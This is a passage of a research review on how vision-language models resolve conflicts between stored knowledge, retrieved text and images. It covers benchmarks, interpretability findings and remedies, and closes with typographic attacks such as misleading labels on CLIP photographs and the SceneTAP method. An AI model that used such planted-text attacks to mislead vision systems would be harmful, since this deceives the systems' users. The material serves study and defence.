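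The kind of fact mattered more than the choice of model. In multiple-choice questions, the four models kept their answer 85% to 96% of the time when the text gave a false occupation, but only 4% to 32% of the time when it gave a false birth year. For brands, they kept it 81% to 96% of the time when the text gave a false main product, but only 3% to 23% of the time when it gave a false founding year. The models may have had low confidence in the years, in which case following the text was sensible. MMKC-Bench counts any answer a model gives without evidence as its stored knowledge, even if the answer is a guess.

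Jia and colleagues also asked the models whether the evidence contained a conflict. Given the full false description, the models detected between 51% and 76% of the wrong facts, and they reported a conflict in 2% to 34% of the cases that had none. Given only one sentence, InternVL3-8B detected 35% of the wrong facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 72%. These scores are moderate for a yes-or-no question, and they come from a separate task, so a model that reports a conflict when asked may still miss it while answering an ordinary question.

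### The same subject as a picture or a name

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested a model only on facts it knew, and compared naming a subject with showing its picture. The model first read a short text passage with one false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. It then received either the tower's name or its picture, followed by a question about where the tower is. The prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, so either answer followed the instructions.

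The researchers started with 37,970 such conflicts about celebrities, buildings and artworks. They kept a conflict only if the model could name the subject from its picture and give the true fact from both the picture and the name. This left about 1,100 to 2,600 conflicts for most models, mainly because the models failed to recognise most of the buildings and artworks. The results therefore concern famous subjects.

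The table gives the percentage of answers that kept to the remembered fact, for the three kinds of fact with the largest differences.

| Model | Occupation, name | Occupation, picture | Building's country, name | Building's country, picture | Artist, name | Artist, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 25 | 2 | 83 | 6 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49 | 77 | 89 | 99 | 26 | 75 |
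| Ministral-3-14B | 60 | 75 | 91 | 98 | 37 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26 | 61 | 22 | 35 | 4 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43 | 60 | 81 | 83 | 24 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14 | 22 | 35 | 56 | 15 | 24 |

In every model except Gemma-3-27B, a picture made the model more likely to keep to a fact it remembered. This is surprising because earlier studies found that VLMs recall facts less reliably from a picture than from a name. Someone who photographs a painting may therefore get a different answer from someone who types its title, even if both systems retrieve the same passage. The photographer's answer is better if the passage is wrong and worse if the passage corrects an error in the model's memory.

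Birth years were again an exception. No model kept to the true year in more than 7% of cases, whether the input was a name or a picture. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this result, since the models had already given the right year without answer options. Years seem easier to overwrite than occupations. This may be because an occupation, unlike a birth year, fits with many other facts the model has learned about a person.

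### Why a picture might protect a memory

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Earlier research on language models found that MLPs at the position of a name add facts about its subject, and that later attention heads collect the fact the question asks for. Paraselli and colleagues propose that a false passage interferes with this process for names but comes too late for pictures:

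1. When the model reaches the name "Eiffel Tower", early attention heads connect it with the same name in the passage.
2. This connection suppresses the MLPs that would otherwise supply the remembered country, so the model answers Tokyo.
3. When the tower appears as a picture, its vectors don't resemble the name until later layers. The early heads can't connect the picture with the passage in time, the MLPs supply the remembered country, and the model answers France.

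They tested this with three interventions on the smallest model of each family. For the first two, they measured M, the log-probability of the remembered answer minus that of the passage's answer, which is the same kind of measure Jiang and colleagues used.

First, they switched off the MLPs at the positions of the name or picture, five layers at a time. M fell sharply for pictures and much less for names, as expected if the passage has already suppressed the MLPs for names.

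In the second test, the researchers stopped the positions of the name or picture from attending to the passage. M rose strongly for names and only slightly for pictures. When they repeated the test with the MLPs' outputs held at their normal values, most of the rise for names disappeared. Attention to the passage therefore seems to affect M mainly by changing the MLPs' outputs.

In the third test, called back-patching, the researchers ran the model without the false passage, copied the picture's vectors from a later layer, and inserted them at the first layer of a run with the passage. The share of remembered answers fell close to the share for names. The effect was weakest in Ministral, which also gave more answers that matched neither source when the vectors came from very late layers.

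Together these tests support the explanation, but they don't show how the MLPs recognise a picture well enough to supply facts about it before its vectors are similar enough to the name's for the attention heads to make the connection. The difference between names and pictures also doesn't appear in every model, since Gemma-3-27B suppressed the MLPs for both.

Asking the models to identify the subject and reason before answering didn't reliably help. The difference between pictures and names went from 24 to 27 points in Qwen, from 27 to 16 in Gemma and from 30 to 31 in Ministral. Gemma's gap narrowed because it answered from memory more often for names. Changing the passage to read "the entity pictured is located in Tokyo", beside the same photograph that appeared in the question, worked better. The models then followed the passage about as often as they did for names. A different photograph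 of the same subject had less effect, which suggests that the model matches the two images more easily than the two mentions of the tower.

### The same passage as text or as an image

A retrieved passage can also be an image, such as a scanned page or a screenshot. Lee and colleagues gave 13 models the same passage either as text or as a plain image of that text. The plain image lacks the extra clues that come with writing in a photographed scene. Each passage contradicted an answer the model had given consistently from memory. When that answer was wrong, the passage was true, so following the passage was sometimes right.

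The researchers asked each question three times with the passage. They counted the passage as followed only if all three answers matched it. If F(image) and F(text) are the shares of questions on which this happened, the image-over-text gap is

G = 100 × (F(image) − F(text)) / (F(image) + F(text))

G runs from −100 to 100 and is positive if the model follows the image more often. The researchers used two older collections of passages. ConflictQA contains the fluent paragraphs that Xie and colleagues generated with a language model, and NQ-Swap contains passages made by entity substitution.

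| Model | Gap, ConflictQA | Gap, NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.9 | +22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.3 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4o | +9.8 | −14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.6 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +1.5 | +6.7 |
| MiniCPM-o2.6 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| InternVL3-38B | +0.5 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | +3.4 |
| OmniVinci | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.3 | −9.8 |
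| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9.2 | −34.2 |

Nine of the 13 models followed images more often than text on each collection, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards text, though many of the gaps are small. Dividing by the sum of the two rates also obscures how often a model follows the passage at all. On ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 53% of the images and 21% of the texts, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed about 89% and 82%. The format makes far more difference for Claude, but Qwen follows passages in both formats much more often.

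The preference was less stable when a model received a text and an image that supported different wrong answers. On ConflictQA, eight of the 13 models changed their preferred format when the researchers reversed the order, and seven of those eight favoured whichever passage came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 with the image first and +74 with the text first. In both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the image and the two LLaVA models preferred the text.

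How a model prepares images explains part of the difference between model families. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B its images the way LLaVA receives them, as views of 336 by 336 pixels. Qwen's gap on NQ-Swap fell from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The smaller views may have made the words harder to read, in which case the negative gap is weak evidence of which format the model favors. Resizing LLaVA's images in Qwen's way moved its gap by only four points.

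Instructing GPT-5.4 to consider text and images together made it less balanced. With the image first, its gap rose from +1.8 to +71.3. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 conflicts worked somewhat better. The model followed 83% of misleading images, down from 93%, and 84% of reliable ones, up from 80%. Unlike training that teaches a model to reject all added evidence, this fine-tuning reduced errors without making the model ignore reliable images.

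Paraselli and colleagues found that an image made models less likely to follow the passage. Their image showed the subject of the question, while the image here contained the passage itself, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### When the retrieved image is the new evidence

A search can also return photographs, and these can contradict what a model remembers or each other. *KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025), whose framework is also known as SegSub, created such conflicts by editing images from existing tests. One program outlined the object that a question was about, and another changed its colour or shape, or removed it and filled in the background. For questions with two images, the researchers could edit only one, so that two pictures of the same room showed ceilings of different colours.

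When an image was edited to change an object's colour or shape, the models gave the old answer only about 20% of the time. Carragher and colleagues take this as evidence that VLMs can set aside stored knowledge in favour of an image. The test is weaker than the one on celebrities and buildings because nobody checked whether the models had learned the colour of the particular horse or flower in the picture. In a manual check, the new label was right for only 76% of the edited images, so some of the old answers may have been correct.

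The models did much worse when they should have declined to answer. When the object was missing, even the best model said so less than 30% of the time. The strength of the surrounding clues also mattered. ChatGPT recognised that a child in a field was holding nothing, but described a bat in the empty hands of a baseball player in a stadium. When two images disagreed, the untrained models acknowledged it less than 1% of the time and otherwise picked one of the two answers, apparently at random.

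Fine-tuning on about 30,000 edited examples and their originals greatly improved the models' ability to notice missing objects. It also raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points on some of the original questions. To check that the models weren't just detecting signs of editing, the researchers paired questions with unrelated, unedited photographs. Qwen2-VL-7B declined to answer 80% of these on one dataset, up from 11%, but Phi-3's rate rose only from 30% to 36%. The training also seriously hurt performance on ordinary questions with two images that agreed. The models often said they couldn't answer these, apparently because they had learned to treat a second image as a sign of conflict.

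### Using the picture to check a passage

CC-VQA, the method that Hong and colleagues developed, uses the image to decide between memory and retrieved text. It requires no training. For a question about a mushroom, it works as follows:

1. The model writes down its own answer and what it remembers about the subject, so that its stored knowledge becomes one more passage.
2. For each passage, it describes which visible features support the conclusion.
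3. It compares these descriptions and identifies the details on which the passages disagree, such as the shape of the stem. This summary goes into the final prompt.
4. A separate model scores how closely each sentence relates to the image and the question. The least relevant sentences get less weight.
5. As the model writes its answer, the method adjusts the probabilities of the next token according to how strongly the sources conflict and how relevant their sentences are.

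The fourth step changes the position numbers that tell a transformer where each token is. Normally each token's number is one higher than the last. In sentences with low relevance, CC-VQA increases the number by only 0.5, so these sentences stay in the context but span a smaller range of positions.

CC-VQA raised accuracy on InfoSeek from 41.8% with ordinary retrieval to 45.1%, and on E-VQA, another test of encyclopedic questions, from 31.2% to 36.1%. In the sample of 10,000 questions, the share of answers that retrieval corrected grew from 16.8% to 18.6%, and the share that it spoiled fell from 10.5% to 7.7%. The gains therefore don't come from making the model more likely to keep its original answer. Comparing the visible features contributed 1.9 of the 3.6 points gained on this sample, more than either of the other two components.

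Better searching alone wouldn't remove the problem. When Hong and colleagues included the correct passage among the three given to the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered only 55.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.5% for CC-VQA. CC-VQA should help most when the conflict is about what the picture shows, because the shape of a stem can show that a passage describes the wrong mushroom. It should help less when the conflict is over whether Elon Musk was born in 1971 or 1974, since a photograph of him can't settle that.

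## Unusual pictures and text that supports the ordinary answer

A photograph can show a strawberry's color, though not a fact like Elon Musk's birth date. If the strawberry in the picture is blue, the image contradicts what a VLM has learned about strawberries, and a model that answers from memory will be wrong. Pictures like this test how strongly stored knowledge competes with the image when there is no false text. If a sentence supporting the ordinary answer, red, is then added, both the text and the model's stored knowledge conflict with the image.

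### Pictures that defy common sense

In *AUTOHALLUSION*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024) made unusual pictures by editing scenes to contradict a model's expectations. They first asked the model which objects it expected to find together. Then they either pasted in an object that didn't belong, such as a cooking pot in an office, added only one of two objects that usually appear together, or erased an object you would expect from the rest of the scene. They then asked the model whether the pasted or missing object was in the picture and where it was.

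Across five models, this method produced errors on 97.7% of generated scenes and 98.7% of real photographs. These are success rates for a search in which the researchers asked several questions about each picture and counted a success if any answer was wrong or two answers contradicted each other. GPT-4V failed on 93.0% of the pictures even when the pasted object suited the scene, and on 96.0% when it didn't. The gap was wider for questions about whether the object was there. GPT-4V got at least one of these wrong for 62.0% of the out-of-place objects and 27.5% of the suitable ones. It correctly answered 66.0% of a fixed set of questions that Wu and colleagues selected afterwards.

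Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Insight Over Sight*, built a test called ConflictVis from scenes that are possible but unlikely, such as a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen. They took subjects, actions and places from a collection of common-sense statements and measured how well any two parts x and y go together:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] / (−log₂ P(x, y))

A language model estimated the probabilities. The score is positive if the two parts occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. Liu and colleagues chose pairs with high scores, such as a waitress and a kitchen, and added an action or place that had a low score with that pair. An image generator drew the scenes and people discarded the bad pictures. Each of the remaining 374 images came with a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice question and an open question, for a total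 of 1,122 questions.

The researchers measured reliance on memory with the memorisation ratio. It works like the text preference ratio, but replaces the text-only answer with the answer the model gives without the picture.

GPT-4o answered 89.9% of all the questions correctly but only 74.9% of the yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 56.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and its memorisation ratio on them was 43.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that models are quick to deny an odd event when the question states it. But the right answer to these questions was yes, because they described the pictures correctly. A general tendency to answer no would therefore produce the same ratio as reliance on memory.

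Models also did worse on unusual actions (73.9% correct on average) than on unusual places (85.2%). A theatre fills the whole background of a picture, but the only sign that someone is signing a bill may be the position of a hand. Memory may therefore affect answers most when there is little visual evidence.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score from 84.6% to 67.7% and GPT-4o's from 89.9% to 86.1%. The models tended to use common sense to explain away the odd scene, and some contradicted themselves or declined to answer. Adding "Please focus on the visual information" raised LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score to 89.4% and GPT-4o's to 90.5%.

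### Ordinary and unusual versions of the same picture

A model may answer wrongly about a six-fingered hand because it relies on prior knowledge or because it perceives the image poorly. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, tried to separate these two causes by generating 300 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. In one pair, a chicken has six wings in one picture and two in the other. The pairs are split equally among numbers, attributes such as colour and material, and relationships such as mice hunting cats. The model receives each picture separately, with the same question.

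The table gives accuracy for six of the eight models in the main comparison. The last column gives the share of wrong multiple-choice answers about unusual pictures that would have been right for the ordinary picture.

| Model | Yes-or-no, unusual | Yes-or-no, ordinary | Multiple choice, unusual | Multiple choice, ordinary | Errors on the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 58.2% |
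| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.7% | 91.3% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75.9% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 95.5% | 81.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 64.7% | 94.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 64.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 94.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 93.3% | 58.9% | 94.6% | 73.2% |

The yes-or-no results are hard to interpret. A typical question asks whether the chicken has two wings and not six, so the right answer is yes for the ordinary picture and no for the unusual one. A model that tends to answer yes would show a large gap between its scores on the two kinds of picture, even if common sense had no influence. A cautious model that often answers no would show a small gap, and Chen and colleagues think this may partly explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better on the unusual pictures.

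The multiple-choice results avoid this problem and still show a gap for every model. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would fall on the ordinary answer about a third of the time. The actual shares are much higher, though this may be partly because the other two wrong options are less plausible. For GPT-5.4, the ordinary answer accounted for 88% of errors on attributes but only 54% of errors on numbers, so some of its mistakes about fingers and wings are probably simple miscounts.

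In Chen and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL models trained to reason before answering were more accurate on the unusual pictures than versions that answer directly, at all four model sizes. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy over both kinds of question was 51.5% for the reasoning version and 43.5% for the direct one. Liu and colleagues mostly prompted older models that had no such training, which may be why answering step by step hurt performance in their experiment.

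*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger shortfall. Its benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 question-and-answer items about generated pictures, such as a black banana or a burning ice cube. The items were selected from 18,000 candidates, which five people checked for mismatched pictures and for questions that gave away the answer. The best commercial model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.0%, and people scored 96.0%.

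The scoring rule accounts for part of this gap. Lin and colleagues ask about six things in each picture, including the objects, their colours and how they relate to each other. If pᵢⱼ is the model's correctness on question j about picture i, its score for the picture is its worst result:

score for picture i = min(pᵢ₁, …, pᵢ₆)

A model therefore gets no credit for a picture if it answers even one question wrong. If it got 92% of individual questions right and its errors were independent, it would score about 61%. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on ordinary pictures under the same rule, so 26 points is a better estimate of how much the unusual content lowered its score. GPT-4.1 also wrote the captions and questions, which may have helped it. The other commercial models in the test were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four are old, so the scores don't describe current systems.

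Lin and colleagues also replaced the pictures with noise. On one type of question about ordinary scenes, the models still answered more than 95% correctly on average, but they scored much lower on the corresponding questions about unusual scenes. The two sets of questions differed, since the ordinary ones asked what an object is for, which rarely requires a picture. Still, the result shows how a model can do well on questions about ordinary pictures without using the pictures.

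### Components that favour the picture or memory

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked inside smaller models for the parts that determine whether the output follows the picture or stored knowledge. Their paper, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 generated pictures of absurd scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence that would naturally end one way according to common sense and another way according to the picture. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

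To find the responsible components, the researchers converted each attention head's output into word scores and checked whether it favoured "moon" or "sun". Only a few heads consistently favoured either word, and most of these were in the last layers. The 20 heads that most favoured the word matching the picture directed 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the 20 that most favoured the ordinary word. The MLPs, which earlier research links to stored facts, also tended to favour the ordinary word.

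Ortu and colleagues then changed how strongly these heads attended to each source when the model chose its next word:

image attention of the picture heads × (1 − λ)

text attention of the memory heads × (1 + λ)

A positive λ weakens the picture's influence and strengthens that of memory, and a negative λ does the opposite. Before the change, LLaVA-NeXT favored the ordinary word over the word matching the picture in 27% of cases. Adjusting λ could raise this to 74% or lower it to 16%. In Gemma3-12B, it could raise the share to 83%. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Weakening the picture heads left scores on POPE unchanged, so the models could still tell whether an object was present.

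The picture heads' attention can show which part of the image caused the answer. Blanking out the 10% to 30% of image patches that these heads attended to most made LLaVA-NeXT give the ordinary word much more often, while blanking out random patches made little difference.

Unlike the unfinished sentence, the blue-strawberry questions in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* specify which source the model should use, by asking for either the colour in the picture or the usual colour. The study tested five models with between 3 and 10 billion parameters. Their accuracy on questions about the usual colour was at least 91.7% when the picture showed that colour. It fell to between 17.7% and 55.7% when the picture showed the wrong colour, because the models often reported the colour they saw.

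The researchers searched for the heads that make the difference, using only pictures on which a model had answered both questions correctly:

1. They showed the blue strawberry, asked about its usual colour, and recorded what each head produced just before the answer.
2. They repeated this with the question about the colour in the picture.
3. They copied one head's output from the first run (the source) into the second (the target) and measured how far the answer moved, then did the same in the other direction.

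If D is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue", the effect of copying one head is

R = (D after copying − D in the target run) / (D in the source run − D in the target run)

R is 0 if the head makes no difference, and 1 if copying this single output has the same effect on D as changing the whole question. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network.

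Ablating the heads that supported the switch changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but disrupted only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. The researchers conclude that these models report what they see by default and need a few extra heads to report what they know instead. Some of these heads seem to redirect information, and others, in later layers, directly promote the colour word in the answer.

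Because the two questions differ in wording, the heads may partly be responding to the instruction to use memory, and may not be resolving a conflict between sources. When the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the picture, ablation disrupted 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. Ablation still disrupted visual answers less often than remembered ones, but the gap was smaller than the first test suggests. The pattern also held on WHOOPS! pictures, where ablation changed 38% to 59% of the remembered answers and 4% to 14% of the visual ones. However, the test used only 17 to 33 of these pictures per model, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

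These models describe the picture when asked what is usual. The larger models in CDH-Bench do the opposite, giving the usual answer to questions about the picture. A likely reason is that some oddities are easier to see than others. A blue strawberry is blue all over, and the search for heads excluded any picture whose colour the model had misread. A sixth finger is easy to miss, and a model that misses it can only answer from memory.

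### Adding a sentence that supports the ordinary answer

Lai and Huang combined unusual pictures with false text. They used 499 abnormal images from WHOOPS! and 499 normal photographs from ImageNet. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and the answer that the picture supports. It also wrote a true sentence about the scene, an irrelevant sentence, and a false sentence that confidently describes a scene the picture doesn't show. With an abnormal image, the false sentence supports the ordinary answer, so it mentions sugar if the picture shows someone putting salt in coffee.

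Lai and Huang call the resulting errors contextual sycophancy, by analogy with sycophancy towards users, because here the pressure comes from a caption or a retrieved passage. Besides the text-following rate, they report a sycophancy rate, which counts only the answers that adopt the false claim and are also wrong about the picture. Let Fᵢ be 1 if answer i contains the main claim of the false text and 0 if it doesn't, so that the text-following rate is the average of F. Let Eᵢ be 1 if the answer is wrong about the picture and 0 otherwise. For N answers,

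sycophancy rate = (F₁E₁ + F₂E₂ + … + F_N E_N) / N

GPT-4o-mini judged F and E in separate calls. An answer that was uncertain because the model couldn't see the evidence got half a mark for accuracy and did not count as an error in the sycophancy rate. An author checked 719 of the judge's accuracy decisions and accepted 718. That supports the scoring, but nobody separately checked whether the answers Gemini wrote matched the pictures.

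GPT-5.1 had a text-following rate of 92.0% and a sycophancy rate of 89.0% on the abnormal images. These rates overstate the influence of the text, because the false sentence supports the answer that the model would probably give from memory. A model that ignored the sentence and answered "sugar" from memory would still count as following it. The change in accuracy from the image-only baseline is more informative. On abnormal images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 18 points, from 26.3% with the image alone to 7.9% with the false text. On normal images, where the false text contradicts both the picture and stored knowledge, it fell by 25 points, from 64.0% to 39.1%.

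The next table gives accuracy on the abnormal images for all six models. "Plain prompt" means the model received the picture and the text together, with an instruction to prioritise the picture if the two conflicted.

| Model | Image only | True text, plain prompt | False text, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 17.8% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 44.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% |
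| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 29.3% | 52.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 38.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 60.1% | 77.8% |

Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the false text than with the picture alone. The other five models did better with the false text than with the picture alone or with true text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 8.6% with the picture alone to 52.3% with the false text.

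Lai and Huang explain this by saying that text can either contaminate a model's reading of the picture or act as a scaffold that helps the model identify what it shows. They put GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking in the first group, because even true text lowered their accuracy, and the other three models in the second. The two Qwen3-VL models fall into different groups despite coming from the same family, which suggests that later training affects how a model uses text.

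### Questions about what is usual

The wording of the questions may explain some of these results more simply. Many ask what is usually or typically the case, such as which utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl. The picture for that question shows a fork, so Lai and Huang count "fork" as right and "spoon" as wrong. The strawberry experiment instead counted the remembered answer as right when a question included "usually". Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8.6% may therefore mean only that it answered the questions as written.

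The prompts could explain why false text helped. With the picture alone, the models were told to answer based on the image. With text, they were also told to prioritise the visual evidence in a conflict. A false sentence creates such a conflict, which gives the model a reason to name the fork. A true sentence agrees with the picture, so the instruction doesn't apply and the model is free to answer that people eat soup with a spoon. This would explain why five of the models did better with false text, but not why GPT-5.1 did worst with it despite the instruction.

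GPT-5.1's accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the false claim. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two milder versions of each false sentence. The weak version only hints at the claim, for example by saying that the scene resembles a woman holding balloons, while the medium version states it with fewer details. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 39.1% with the weak version and 48.3% with the medium one, both higher than without text, but it fell to 7.9% with the full version. The full sentences averaged 17 words, compared with 9.5 for the medium ones, and were far more likely to assert outright what the image showed. Because the versions differ in several ways at once, it isn't clear which feature caused the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, by contrast, rose with each stronger version.

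### Describing the picture before reading the text

Lai and Huang's remedy keeps the text out of sight while the model looks at the picture. If V is the picture, Q the question and C the accompanying text, the model M runs twice:

W = M(V, Q)

A = M(Q, C, W)

In the first call, the model writes a description W of the visual evidence relevant to the question and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. In the second call, it weighs this description against the text and gives the answer A. It is instructed to trust the description if the confidence is above 0.7 and the description and text disagree. It may fall back on the text if the confidence is below 0.4 or if it wrote in the description that the evidence isn't visible.

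GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text rose from 7.9% to 84.2%, and its text-following rate fell from 92.0% to 8.4%. To find out which part of the procedure caused these changes, the researchers also tested a single call with a stronger instruction to rely on the picture, and a two-call version in which the model could read the text while writing the description.

| Model | Plain prompt | Stronger instruction | Two calls, text visible in both | Two calls, text hidden at first |
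|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 50.5% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 68.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Hiding the text from the first call added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 but only 3.5 to 8.2 points for four of the others, and Kimi-K2.5 lost about five. Most of the improvement came from the instructions and from splitting the task in two. The instructions for the second call also tell the model to answer about this particular picture, regardless of what is typical. This removes the ambiguity of words like "usually", so some of the recovery may come from a clearer question.

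The description alone isn't enough. When the researchers scored GPT-5.1's description as its answer, accuracy was 49.7%. The second call raised accuracy by 20 to 44 points across the six models, though part of that gain may come from turning a long description into a direct answer.

Two of the models did better without the remedy. Kimi-K2.5 scored highest with the stronger instruction, and Qwen3-VL Instruct with the plain prompt. Qwen3-VL Instruct lost details when it described the picture first. It called a cricket "grasshopper or katydid" and reported that no tool was visible in a picture where it had previously identified a screwdriver. The second call can't recover details missing from the description because it doesn't receive the picture.

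Lai and Huang also tested an alternative that needs only one call. GPT-5.1 listed the visual evidence, listed what the text claimed, stated whether they conflicted, and then answered. This brought its accuracy to 73.5%. Having GPT-5.1 describe the picture first in an extra call, without a rule for resolving conflicts, barely helped, and accuracy reached only 11.8%. The full remedy takes about one and a half times as long as an ordinary answer.

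### When another model writes the false text

All of these results depend on sentences that Gemini 3 Flash wrote. As a check, Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new text for 100 of the abnormal images, kept the pictures and correct answers the same, and retested four of the models. In this table, "Describe first" means the full remedy, in which the first call doesn't include the text.

| Model | Gemini's false text, plain prompt | GPT-4o's false text, plain prompt | Gemini's false text, describe first | GPT-4o's false text, describe first |
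|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 68.0% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 85.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 88.0% | 58.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy with false text rose by 60 points, to 68.0%. With 100 pictures, that figure could be off by about nine points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the change. The remedy still helped GPT-5.1, but the other three models now did better with the plain prompt. On Gemini's text, three of these four models had done better with the remedy.

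The new false sentences probably don't account for the whole 60 points. Kimi-K2.5's descriptions, written without access to the text, scored 32.5% on the full set of pictures and 59.0% on the new subset, and GPT-5.1's rose from 49.7% to 61.0%. Something besides the false text must have made the task easier, perhaps the choice of pictures or a change in the questions, since Lai and Huang mention keeping only the pictures and right answers fixed. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true text also rose, from 17.8% to 93.0%, so the original material was unusually hard for this model even when the text was correct.

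GPT-5.1 followed false text 92% of the time with Gemini's sentences, these questions and this prompt, so it is misleading to treat that figure as the model's general rate. Comparisons between models are not much more reliable. The best and worst of the four models were 70 points apart on Gemini's text but 21 points apart on GPT-4o's, and Qwen3-VL Instruct dropped from first place to third. GPT-5.1 came last both times, so the test shows that it is weaker than the others, but not by how much.

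Xie and colleagues found something similar with text-only models, which were mostly unaffected by swapped names but followed fluent paragraphs. Their two kinds of false text came from different methods, though, whereas here two language models did the same job and an experimenter could easily have picked either. Lai and Huang advise anyone choosing between the plain prompt and their remedy to run a small trial first, with the model and source of text that the finished system will use.

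## Misleading evidence inside the picture

Lai and Huang's remedy hides the accompanying text while a model describes the picture. It can't hide a false claim on a sign in the photograph, because the sign is part of the picture. The scene around the sign may contradict the claim, whereas a retrieved passage rendered as a plain image has no surrounding scene.

### A label on an apple

Researchers noticed this problem early in CLIP, an OpenAI model from January 2021 that scores how well a piece of text fits a picture. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet (Kahn, 2021, *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*). Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that some of its artificial neurons responded to both the image of a thing and its written name. One responded to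 photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

CLIP could therefore confuse a word with the thing it names. It classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note beside it read "iPod", and the technology news site The Decoder also describes a dog that was classified as a pizza. Researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP had to choose a single label, and "iPod" matches something in the photograph, so the error doesn't prove that CLIP failed to detect the apple. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested to Kahn that a fairly small number of extra training examples could break such associations.

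*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes later work that traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's vision encoder. It also describes SceneTAP, a method that uses a language model to plan false text that looks natural in the scene and still misleads VLMs.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For comparison, they covered the word in the note's colour. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the visible word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The researchers also asked VLMs to choose between the object and the word. GPT-4o lost less than 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8, but LLaVA-1.6 lost 39 points at 7 billion parameters and 14 at 34 billion.

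Both LLaVA models use the same version of CLIP as their vision encoder, and its accuracy on its own fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Its output must still contain a good deal of information about the object, since the larger language model could usually produce the right answer. But greater size didn't always help, as Gemma 3 lost more accuracy at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

### Signs that name the wrong place

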